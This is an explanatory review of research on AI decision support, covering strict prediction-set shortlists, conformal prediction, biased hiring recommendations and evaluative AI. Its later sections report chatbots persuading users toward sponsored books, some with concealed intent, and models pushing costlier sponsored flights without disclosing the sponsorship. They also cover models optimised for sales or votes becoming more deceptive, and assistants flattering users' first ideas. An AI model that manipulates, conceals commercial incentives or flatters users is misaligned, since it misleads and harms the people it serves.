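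An AI agent trained on the game rates every burning tile, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose any tile whose rating is within ε (epsilon) of the best. If five tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, the player can choose any of the first three when ε = 0.10. With ε = 0.02 they have to take the top-rated tile, and with ε = 1 they can choose any of the five.

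The system also adds a small random boost, typically around 0.01, to every rating except the best. With this boost, a slight change in ε only slightly changes which tiles are available, so nearby values give similar results. A search algorithm can then test a few values and concentrate on the promising range.

Players did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12, scoring 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. The game's reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the first figure presumably means that about 30% fewer tiles caught fire than when people played unaided.

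The improvement over the agent is small but surprising, because the agent was far better than the unaided players. In the model where a person picks from a list of fixed length, someone that much weaker than the system makes the result worse. The results may differ because ε sets a standard of quality and lets the number of options vary. If one tile is much better than the rest, the AI chooses it. The player chooses only when the AI rates several tiles almost equally, so even a poor choice shouldn't do much harm.

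It is less clear that compulsion was responsible, because the experiment had no lenient version in which players saw the same highlighted tiles but could choose others. It supports narrowing the options but doesn't show whether people need to be stopped from choosing others. The researchers also tried dozens of values of ε and identified the best range from the games themselves, which may make the 2.31% figure too high, although several values did beat the agent. They describe it as a toy game, and they used the same ε in every situation, though a varying one might work better.

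### Lists that vary in length

A separate group of researchers, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), tested whether prediction sets help people who are free to ignore them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, they ran randomised trials on three tasks: recognising objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and the researchers told participants how often.

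People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. The trials can't separate the effects of these two advantages. In a follow-up on the emotion task with longer sets (2.77 items on average instead of 2.49), accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, which suggests that length matters by itself.

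These results support the method more than they support strictness. They don't show complementarity in general, since the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time.

A strict list probably wouldn't have narrowed that gap by much. People using conformal sets on the emotion task were wrong in about 41% of cases. The set omitted the right answer in about 8% of cases, and people answered from outside it in about 8%. Even if all of those cases were errors, that leaves around 25% in which the person picked a wrong answer from a set that contained the right one, a mistake that banning outside answers can't prevent.

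People also chose answers from the conformal sets at rates close to the coverage they had been told (95% against 94% for the photos, and 92% for both on the emotion task). So they went outside the sets about as often as they should have, but not necessarily on the right occasions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez doubt that people can identify those occasions.

### Better lists than conformal ones

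The mistakes people make when choosing from the list depend on which answers appear together. Conformal prediction ignores this and always adds answers in order, starting with the one the classifier ranks highest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati, Straitouri, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be a bad way to choose a list.

Their example has three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When answer 1 is correct, the expert guesses evenly among the options. When answer 2 or 3 is correct, the expert sometimes confuses it with answer 1 but never confuses 2 with 3.

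| Strict list | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1 and 2 | 41% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 49% |
| 2 and 3 | 60% |

The best list leaves out the most likely answer, 1. The expert is then always wrong when the truth is 1, but they would mostly have been wrong in those cases anyway, and they are always right in all other cases. Conformal prediction can't produce this list. The same effect makes a disagreeing curator useful in Song and colleagues' model.

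Finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and even getting close is hard in general. De Toni and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the answer that most improves the expert's predicted accuracy. This prediction requires a table of how often the expert mistakes each answer for each other answer. In one of their tests, the right answer and the wrong answer most easily confused with it appeared together one-third to one-half as often as with conformal prediction, although the lists were longer overall.

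They also simulated experts on the photos from the image study. At the noise level that study used, the simulated expert was right 77.1% of the time alone, 91.9% with the best conformal lists and 92.5% with the greedy ones. The classifier alone was right 85.7% of the time. On noisier photos, the expert was right 87.4% of the time with the greedy lists and 86.0% with the conformal ones. Most of the improvement came from having a well-tuned strict list of either kind. The greedy lists added little, though they require measuring each expert's confusions, and real people might gain less from them because the simulated expert behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed.

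### When the right answer is missing

A strict list can make people fail when they would have succeeded alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) address this objection to their own design in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, and call such a failure counterfactual harm. Under the monotonicity assumption, it happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the right answer isn't on the list.

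A doctor might diagnose 760 out of 1,000 patients correctly without help and 860 with a strict list. The list omits the right diagnosis for 60 patients, and the doctor would have got 35 of those right without it. So the list helps 135 patients and harms 35. The designer can estimate the number harmed from the doctor's unaided diagnoses, without trying the system on anyone. Straitouri and colleagues' method lets the designer set a limit on average harm and finds the thresholds that stay under it. Using answers from two studies with people, they found that some of the thresholds that gave the best accuracy caused more harm.

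Suggestions that people can reject also do harm, because people sometimes follow a wrong one when they would have been right alone. But a doctor who follows bad advice could have refused it. If a strict list leaves out the right diagnosis, the doctor can't choose it and may still be held responsible for the result.

An emergency switch is the natural remedy, and the 2022 paper allows for one. It also brings back the original problem, because someone has to judge when the circumstances are extreme enough to use it. This may not matter much if people use the switch rarely and only on strong evidence, but using it whenever the list looks odd to them makes the list lenient again.

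### What the expert knows and the model doesn't

The most serious challenge to strict lists is that experts may have information the model lacks. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this is often the reason for having an expert. If the person knows nothing extra, the researchers expect automation to give the best decisions. If a doctor does know something extra, probabilities based only on the model's data are wrong from the doctor's point of view.

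A doctor restricted to the list can still use extra knowledge to choose among the diagnoses on it, but not to choose one that isn't there. For example, a patient may mention a recent trip to a place with malaria. If the trip isn't in the model's data and the model hasn't listed malaria, the doctor can't choose that diagnosis.

The image study can't show how much this matters, because participants had only the picture to go on. That gave them little basis for leaving the list, and they unsurprisingly did it badly. In the invented example above, the "Other" option helps only if people leave good lists less than about 2.4% of the time. A doctor with a positive malaria test could easily meet that standard, but one with a hunch might not.

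There seems to be no trial that compares strict and lenient lists among professionals. Google has built a tool that offers prediction sets for skin conditions, and Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. That study measured whether the tool helped, not whether people should be confined to its suggestions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels that several experts had given to the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones. Each unlikely diagnosis on a strict list gives the user another chance to pick wrongly.

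Hullman and colleagues suggest a possible compromise in which experts can query a set about the outcomes that matter to them. The doctor could check how the model rates malaria before deciding. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) also moves away from the usual arrangement, in which the person gets a single set and then makes the final decision.

### How to choose from a set

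Hullman and colleagues also argue that the best way to use a prediction set is undefined. With an accurate probability for each diagnosis, a doctor can work out which action has the best expected result. A set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so sensible people can use the same set differently.

In their example, three conditions, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the set contains B and C with 95% coverage. Someone who combines the set with these priors gives B about 63%, C about 32% and A 5%. Someone who takes the set at face value gives B and C 50% each. A cautious doctor may ignore the probabilities and choose whatever avoids the worst outcome, perhaps treating the patient for C because an untreated case would be fatal.

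*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) gives a partial answer. It derives the decision rule that minimises expected loss in the worst case consistent with the stated coverage, then works out which sets are best for someone who follows that rule. This approach suits people who want protection against bad surprises, but others may find it too pessimistic.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could reply that they don't need a theory of how people use sets, because they measure how accurate people are and tune the list accordingly. That seems right for a fixed task with plenty of feedback. But Hullman and colleagues worry that settings found by trial and error may stop working after a slight change in the task or the people. A hospital that tunes its lists on senior doctors would have little reason to expect the same lists to suit its trainees.

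### Coverage for some groups and not others

A 95% guarantee holds on average across all cases. If 90% of patients belong to a group with 98% coverage and the other 10% to a group with 68%, overall coverage is still 95%. If doctors can pick only from the list, nearly a third of the smaller group can't get the right diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues note that some published work wrongly describes the guarantee as applying to individual cases.

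Calibrating separately for each group, the obvious fix, gives all groups the same coverage, but it made outcomes less equal in another series of randomised trials (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*). The researchers measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on each group of cases. Ordinary conformal sets helped more with some groups than others, and sets with equal coverage widened the gap.

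This happens because some groups' cases are harder for the model. To raise coverage for a hard group, the system has to show longer lists, and people choose less accurately from longer lists. The easy group's lists get shorter, which helps people with cases that were already easy. The paper recommends instead giving each group lists of the same average length. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) agrees that this is associated with smaller gaps between groups, but points out that it still regulates the lists and not the outcomes.

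Participants in these trials could answer from outside the set, so the results may not carry over to strict lists. Equal length would probably be a worse remedy with strict lists, because it can leave the hard group with lower coverage, and omitting the correct answer from a strict list guarantees an error. A designer would have to measure accuracy for each group directly, which requires enough data from small groups.

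### Matters of taste

This argument depends on the task having a right answer. Calibration needs right answers to calculate the scores, coverage is the chance that the shortlist includes the right answer, and the image study needed right answers to show that people left the list when they shouldn't have. For a matter of taste, such as choosing among three drafts of a personal letter, calibration, coverage and wrongly leaving the list have no obvious meaning.

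People misjudge their own tastes, and those tastes change, so what they choose from the full range is not always the right answer for a designer to calibrate on. With generated letters, there is also no full range to look through.

The argument for strictness is weaker when the task is writing a letter rather than labeling a photo. Someone who rejects a correct label has made an error, but when someone rejects all three drafts of a letter and writes their own, that is usually good evidence that the drafts weren't what they wanted. If they had to send one of the three, more people would use the system's drafts, but it would be hard to call that an improvement in accuracy. People may resent the restriction on answer tasks too, but with a letter there is no gain in accuracy to offset the resentment.

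## The case that AI proposals steer the people who choose

Restricting people to a shortlist makes sense only if the system favours the options most likely to be right. It might instead favour whatever earns its operator a commission, or repeat a prejudice in its training data. Critics of AI proposals argue that letting people make the final choice offers little protection in these cases, because they can overrule the system only if they notice what it favours and still have an opinion of their own.

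Many organisations rely on a person to have the final say. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. The reviewer is meant to catch the system's biases, and Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do.

### Picking job applicants

In the experiment, 528 people in the United States made 1,526 screening decisions online. The jobs came from 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three applicants to interview.

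Four of the five applicants were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and the student or ethnic associations on their résumés indicated their race. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected that person. Each remaining decision therefore included two applicants from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

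Participants made their first decision without AI. For the next three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White applicant. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied the rate at which the models favoured White applicants, about three-quarters on average. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in favour of non-White applicants.

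The table shows how often participants picked a White majority.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour non-White applicants | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favour non-White applicants | 9.3% | 13.8% |

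Steering is most naturally measured against the neutral row. Compared with that baseline, recommending only White applicants for high-status jobs raised the share of White majorities by 41.6 percentage points, and recommending only non-White applicants lowered it by 39.5. With moderate bias, people's picks didn't differ significantly from the AI's rate. But the estimates for moderate bias are rough, and three of the eight comparisons with neutral or no advice weren't statistically significant either.

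Discounting the AI's recommendations didn't reliably protect people from its bias. Among participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them, severe bias changed decisions by 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes (White applicants for high-status jobs, non-White applicants for low-status ones), and by 49.3% when it went against them. People may be better at resisting a prejudice they recognise. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

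Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening, and the rest afterwards. The test measures unconscious associations, here between race and social status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. Taking it first seemed to make picks less stereotyped. For high-status jobs, preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian applicants fell by 12.6%.

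The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% is best read as a trend. It also concerns only the stereotyped link between a job's status and the race of the people picked for it. The test weakened that link, but the paper reports no significant evidence that it made people follow the AI less.

A sceptic could say that the participants behaved sensibly, since taking advice is a reasonable way to choose among four similar applicants in four minutes. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so nobody had to choose between a recommended applicant and a clearly better one. The experiment therefore can't show how far people would follow an AI against their own judgment, and the 90% figure probably overstates it.

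But near-ties are presumably common when several hundred people apply for a dozen interviews. A tie-breaker that nearly always favours the same race is discrimination, even if the employer gets equally good staff. The recruiter is no worse off for following the biased advice, so has little reason to question it, and the applicants who lose interviews never see it.

Similar effects appear outside hiring. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women while seeing an AI system's recommendations. Stereotyped recommendations made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias. Both effects occurred whether the recommendations came without explanation or with short character descriptions written by ChatGPT.

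### Picking a book

Wilson and colleagues varied only which applicants the AI recommended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) separated the effect of a book's place in the list from the effect of how the system described it. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495.

For each person, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". If the presentation had no effect, people would pick these books about 20% of the time, so any higher share is steering.

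Some participants used an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot searched the catalogue and showed books in a swipeable row, again with sponsored books first. It described every book neutrally to one group and was instructed to persuade three others to pick the sponsored books. One of those three groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and for another the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intentions.

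| Interface | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

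(The detection score is the share of a person's guesses about which books the system had promoted that were correct. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

Placement had little effect. The 22.4% for search wasn't significantly above chance, and the 26.8% for chat was only slightly above it. Persuasion added 34.4 points without changing the order, so most of the steering came from how the options were described. Order might matter more when people take the first adequate result, as they often do with a search engine, than when they browse for something to enjoy.

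The chatbot steered people partly by underselling the alternatives. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and it often described the others with a flat sentence or a discouraging caveat. A reader who wanted a historical mystery might get a paragraph on how well the sponsored novel suited their tastes, then a remark that another was slow to start. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books.

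Salvi and colleagues estimated which chatbot tactics were associated with users choosing sponsored books. Users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the chatbot attached caveats to all of the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated them alike. The next largest differences were 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for personal appeals. These are correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. They also can't show whether praise worked, since the models praised nearly every sponsored book.

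This may explain why the labels did so little. Readers can learn from a "Sponsored" label that the system is promoting one book, but not that it is talking down the other four. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. The true reduction could be around 12 points, but even that would leave sponsored books with far more than their 20% share.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model of delegated choice, people protect themselves by refusing anything below a minimum quality. The results also weaken this defence, because someone choosing a book they haven't read has to judge its quality partly from a description the system writes.

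After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the differences between the groups weren't significant. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen to keep it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

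Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates to mean that persuasion produced real conviction. A defender of chatbots could reply that the readers weren't harmed. The experiment can't settle this, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the person's request, and the whole catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. On average, a steered reader got a book about as suitable as the alternatives. A real company may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or worse, and then steering would leave the buyer worse off. Even when it doesn't, it moves sales from some authors to others.

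### One suggestion instead of several

Some systems offer a single suggestion, such as the rest of a sentence. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues studied such suggestions in a March 2026 *Science Advances* paper. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased toward one side. If someone typed "In my view," the AI might continue that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

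When participants then rated their position from 1 to 5, those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who hadn't. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

People who reject every suggestion aren't a random group, so comparing them with unaided writers is less reliable than the main comparison. But they probably include more people who disagreed with the AI from the start, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

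People's attitudes shifted even when they were warned. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News reports that, as a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI.

Unlike a shortlist, a single suggestion gives people nothing to compare it with and arrives while they are still working out what they think, although they can ignore it and write something else. In a shortlist, another candidate can reveal weaknesses in the system's top option, so these results may overstate how much a varied shortlist would shift people's opinions.

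A shortlist can steer people when all its options lean the same way. Suppose a writing assistant offers three drafts of an essay, and all three oppose the death penalty. The writer can choose between a formal draft and an angry one, but sees no argument for the other side. Reading the drafts might change the writer's mind about the death penalty. Researchers couldn't detect that change by comparing the writer's pick with picks made when the same drafts are presented neutrally, because every possible pick opposes the death penalty.

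When a suggestion changes a person's view on the death penalty, asking them afterwards whether the essay expresses their view will tend to make the system look helpful, because they will judge the essay by their new view. The system might have helped, since a person could reasonably find the constitutional argument convincing. The worry is that the tool gave people only one side, while most of them considered it balanced.

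### Where a system's preferences come from

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the system would favour. Real systems can come to favour something in several ways, most directly through an instruction from the operator.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants would favour sponsors. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines that paid a commission, but didn't require it to. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

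Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Companies have since released newer models, but differences this large suggest that the behaviour depends on how a developer trains its models. On average, the models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

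In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and most did so more than half the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored one, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They left out the price 21% of the time, and these omissions came mostly from weaker models. Many of the replies were therefore accurate but lacked information that mattered to the user's choice.

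Operators can also tell models to serve only the customer. When Wu and colleagues did this, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it. Even with this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

These results are more worrying alongside the book experiment, because many models will favour a sponsor after a mild hint and people often pick what a persuasive model favours. But Wu and colleagues had no human customers, and the sponsored books in the other experiment were no worse than the rest, so neither experiment shows how many people would pay nearly double for a flight because a chatbot recommended it.

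A system can also learn preferences that nobody intended. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. When the same models then judged the résumés, most strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

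In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A recruiter who saw only the shortlist couldn't correct this. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

The third source of steering is training that rewards a model for being chosen. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models became more deceptive even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

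The audiences weren't real people, and a large percentage rise can start from a low level. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If exaggeration makes a candidate more likely to be picked, and training rewards picks, the model will learn to exaggerate even if the operator doesn't want it to. The bias in this case is toward getting candidates picked, so the system may oversell whichever one is easiest to sell.

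### Advice from a system with no side to promote

The main reply to the critics is that their experiments show what a biased system can do but provide little evidence of how much ordinary systems steer people. Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI, and other researchers instructed the book chatbot to persuade and the writing assistant to take a side. The reply is fair, although the moderate racial bias in the simulation was modeled on the rates of real models, and the flight test suggests that a hint from an operator is often enough to make a system steer people.

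The low stakes also weaken this evidence. Online participants had little reason to care which fictional applicant got an interview, and most valued the e-book at less than a dollar. People might resist steering more when the outcome matters to them.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice with real money and no instruction to persuade. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

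Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences weren't significant. Participants still rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Their high ratings are therefore weak evidence that the advice changed what they did.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI accommodated the user's point of view. When they asked it directly how to split £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

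The study is good evidence that a chatbot needn't steer people much if it isn't promoting a particular choice. It is weaker evidence that such a chatbot has no effect, because the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several pounds. It also doesn't show that higher stakes protect people from a system that does promote a particular choice. Nobody told this model to argue for a particular amount, and people may have firmer views about giving away £97 than about which novel to read.

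A system that readily agrees with a user's first idea doesn't steer them toward its own preferred option, but it isn't much use to someone who wants help finding mistakes in their thinking.

### When people correct the system

Professionals may do better than online participants. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use or skip the list and could always run their own searches. The search results hid names, photos and gender.

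Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If Jobindex had simply contacted the algorithm's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70, meaning women would have been about 30% less likely than men to hear about a job. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the algorithm's list and 0.85 when they checked it before searching. The algorithm may have learned its bias from choices recruiters made in the years when they could see names and photos.

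Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. A comparison within the jobs where they did check it is more informative. For those jobs, the algorithm's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71. The people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap to equal rates. The recruiters' own searches afterwards came closer still, at 0.88.

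So the recruiters partly corrected the list, which is more than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did. The Danish recruiters had professional experience and could search beyond the system's proposals, but the data can't show which mattered more. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes followed a wrong AI prediction after getting the answer right on their own. Equal rates are also an imperfect target, because the ratio doesn't account for who was qualified for each job.

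Correcting a system can also make things worse. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of job tests at 15 service-sector firms, in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The review cautions that this doesn't make less human discretion better everywhere. Still, the finding weakens the view that any agreement with a system is a failure of judgment. Managers who overrule a sound test for a weak reason and recruiters who notice that a list contains too few women are both exercising independent judgment. An employer can tell the two apart only by checking how the people hired turn out, but Jobindex, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it contacts get the job.

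## The case for giving evidence instead of a recommendation

If people tend to choose whatever the system recommends, designers could build systems that don't recommend an option. Miller (2023) proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The system gives evidence for and against each option, and the person decides which to investigate and which to choose.

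Miller introduces the idea with two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. Most AI decision tools work like Bluster, an approach Miller calls recommendation-driven support. Evaluative AI would work like Prudence, providing hypothesis-driven support. At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

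According to Miller, people who get a recommendation often fixate on it or dismiss it. Explanations haven't reliably solved this, partly because people pay little attention to them. An explanation also supports only the system's answer, so someone who disagrees gets no help in testing their own idea. In Miller's view, delaying the recommendation changes only when people see it.

Miller also draws on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. In a 2003 study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

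The proposal is for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to think. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made quickly or in large numbers.

### One diagnosis, two interfaces

Miller's main example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system narrows these to melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The percentages below, which are invented, show how often each sign appears with each diagnosis.

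| Sign | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 10% (−1.1) | 50% (+1.6) | 10% (−1.1) |
| Occasional bleeding | 30% (−0.2) | 60% (+1.1) | 10% (−1.5) |
| Recent colour change | 60% (+1.4) | 10% (−1.4) | 20% (−0.6) |
| Total weight | +0.1 | +1.3 | −3.2 |

The numbers in brackets are weights of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build a hypothesis-driven system:

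weight of sign *x* for diagnosis *h* = ln [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Bleeding appears in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and in an average of 20% of cases of the other two conditions. The ratio is 3, so the weight of bleeding as evidence for basal cell carcinoma is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Suppose the patient has all three signs, the three conditions are equally common, and the signs occur independently within each condition. A recommendation-driven system would show a ranked list: basal cell carcinoma 60%, melanoma 36%, actinic keratosis 4%. The doctor has to decide whether to trust it. A doctor who suspects melanoma learns that the system ranks basal cell carcinoma higher, but not what evidence supports melanoma.

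A hypothesis-driven system would show the three diagnoses in no particular order, with the signs for and against each. The doctor has to choose a diagnosis to test, check that each sign is real and relevant, and weigh the signs together. This is more work, but it lets the doctor correct the evidence. If the patient mentions the scar came from an old burn, the doctor can disregard the scar. The remaining two signs make melanoma the most likely diagnosis, at 69%, and basal cell carcinoma 23% likely. From the ranked list alone, the doctor couldn't tell that the order depended on the scar.

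Anyone who adds up the columns can still recover the recommendation, since the totals put the diagnoses in the same order as the ranked list. The design therefore helps most when the person knows something about the evidence that the system doesn't. Working versions exist, including one in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) that takes an image and shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

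### How much evidence people require

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller tested whether recommendations change how people judge evidence. They showed sets of 16 words to 290 people in the UK and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. The sets included words that suggested false themes. Participants did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. The AI's help came from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

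Benk and Miller measured people's answers using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. *H* is the hit rate, the share of real themes that people accepted. *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of false themes that they accepted. *Z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are:

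sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well people tell real themes from false ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence they require before saying yes.

Two people can be equally accurate with very different criteria. Suppose two investigators each check 200 files, half of which really match a suspect:

| Investigator | Matches found | Matches missed | False accusations | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
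|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 30 | 10 | 160 | 1.8 | +0.38 |
| Quick to accuse | 90 | 10 | 30 | 160 | 1.8 | −0.38 |

Both are right 80% of the time, but the second makes three times as many false accusations. A study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between them.

Benk and Miller found a smaller shift of this kind. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups, but the criterion did:

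| Group | What participants saw | Change in *c* from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No AI help | n/a |
| Recommendation | The AI's answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | The answer, reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | The answer and a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty, but no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

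So people required less evidence when they saw a recommendation, even when they could also explore alternatives. The shift was largest when they saw explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of doctors and lay people in which adding explanations to recommendations could do more harm than good. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* adds that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If so, adding evidence to a recommendation may not undo its influence.

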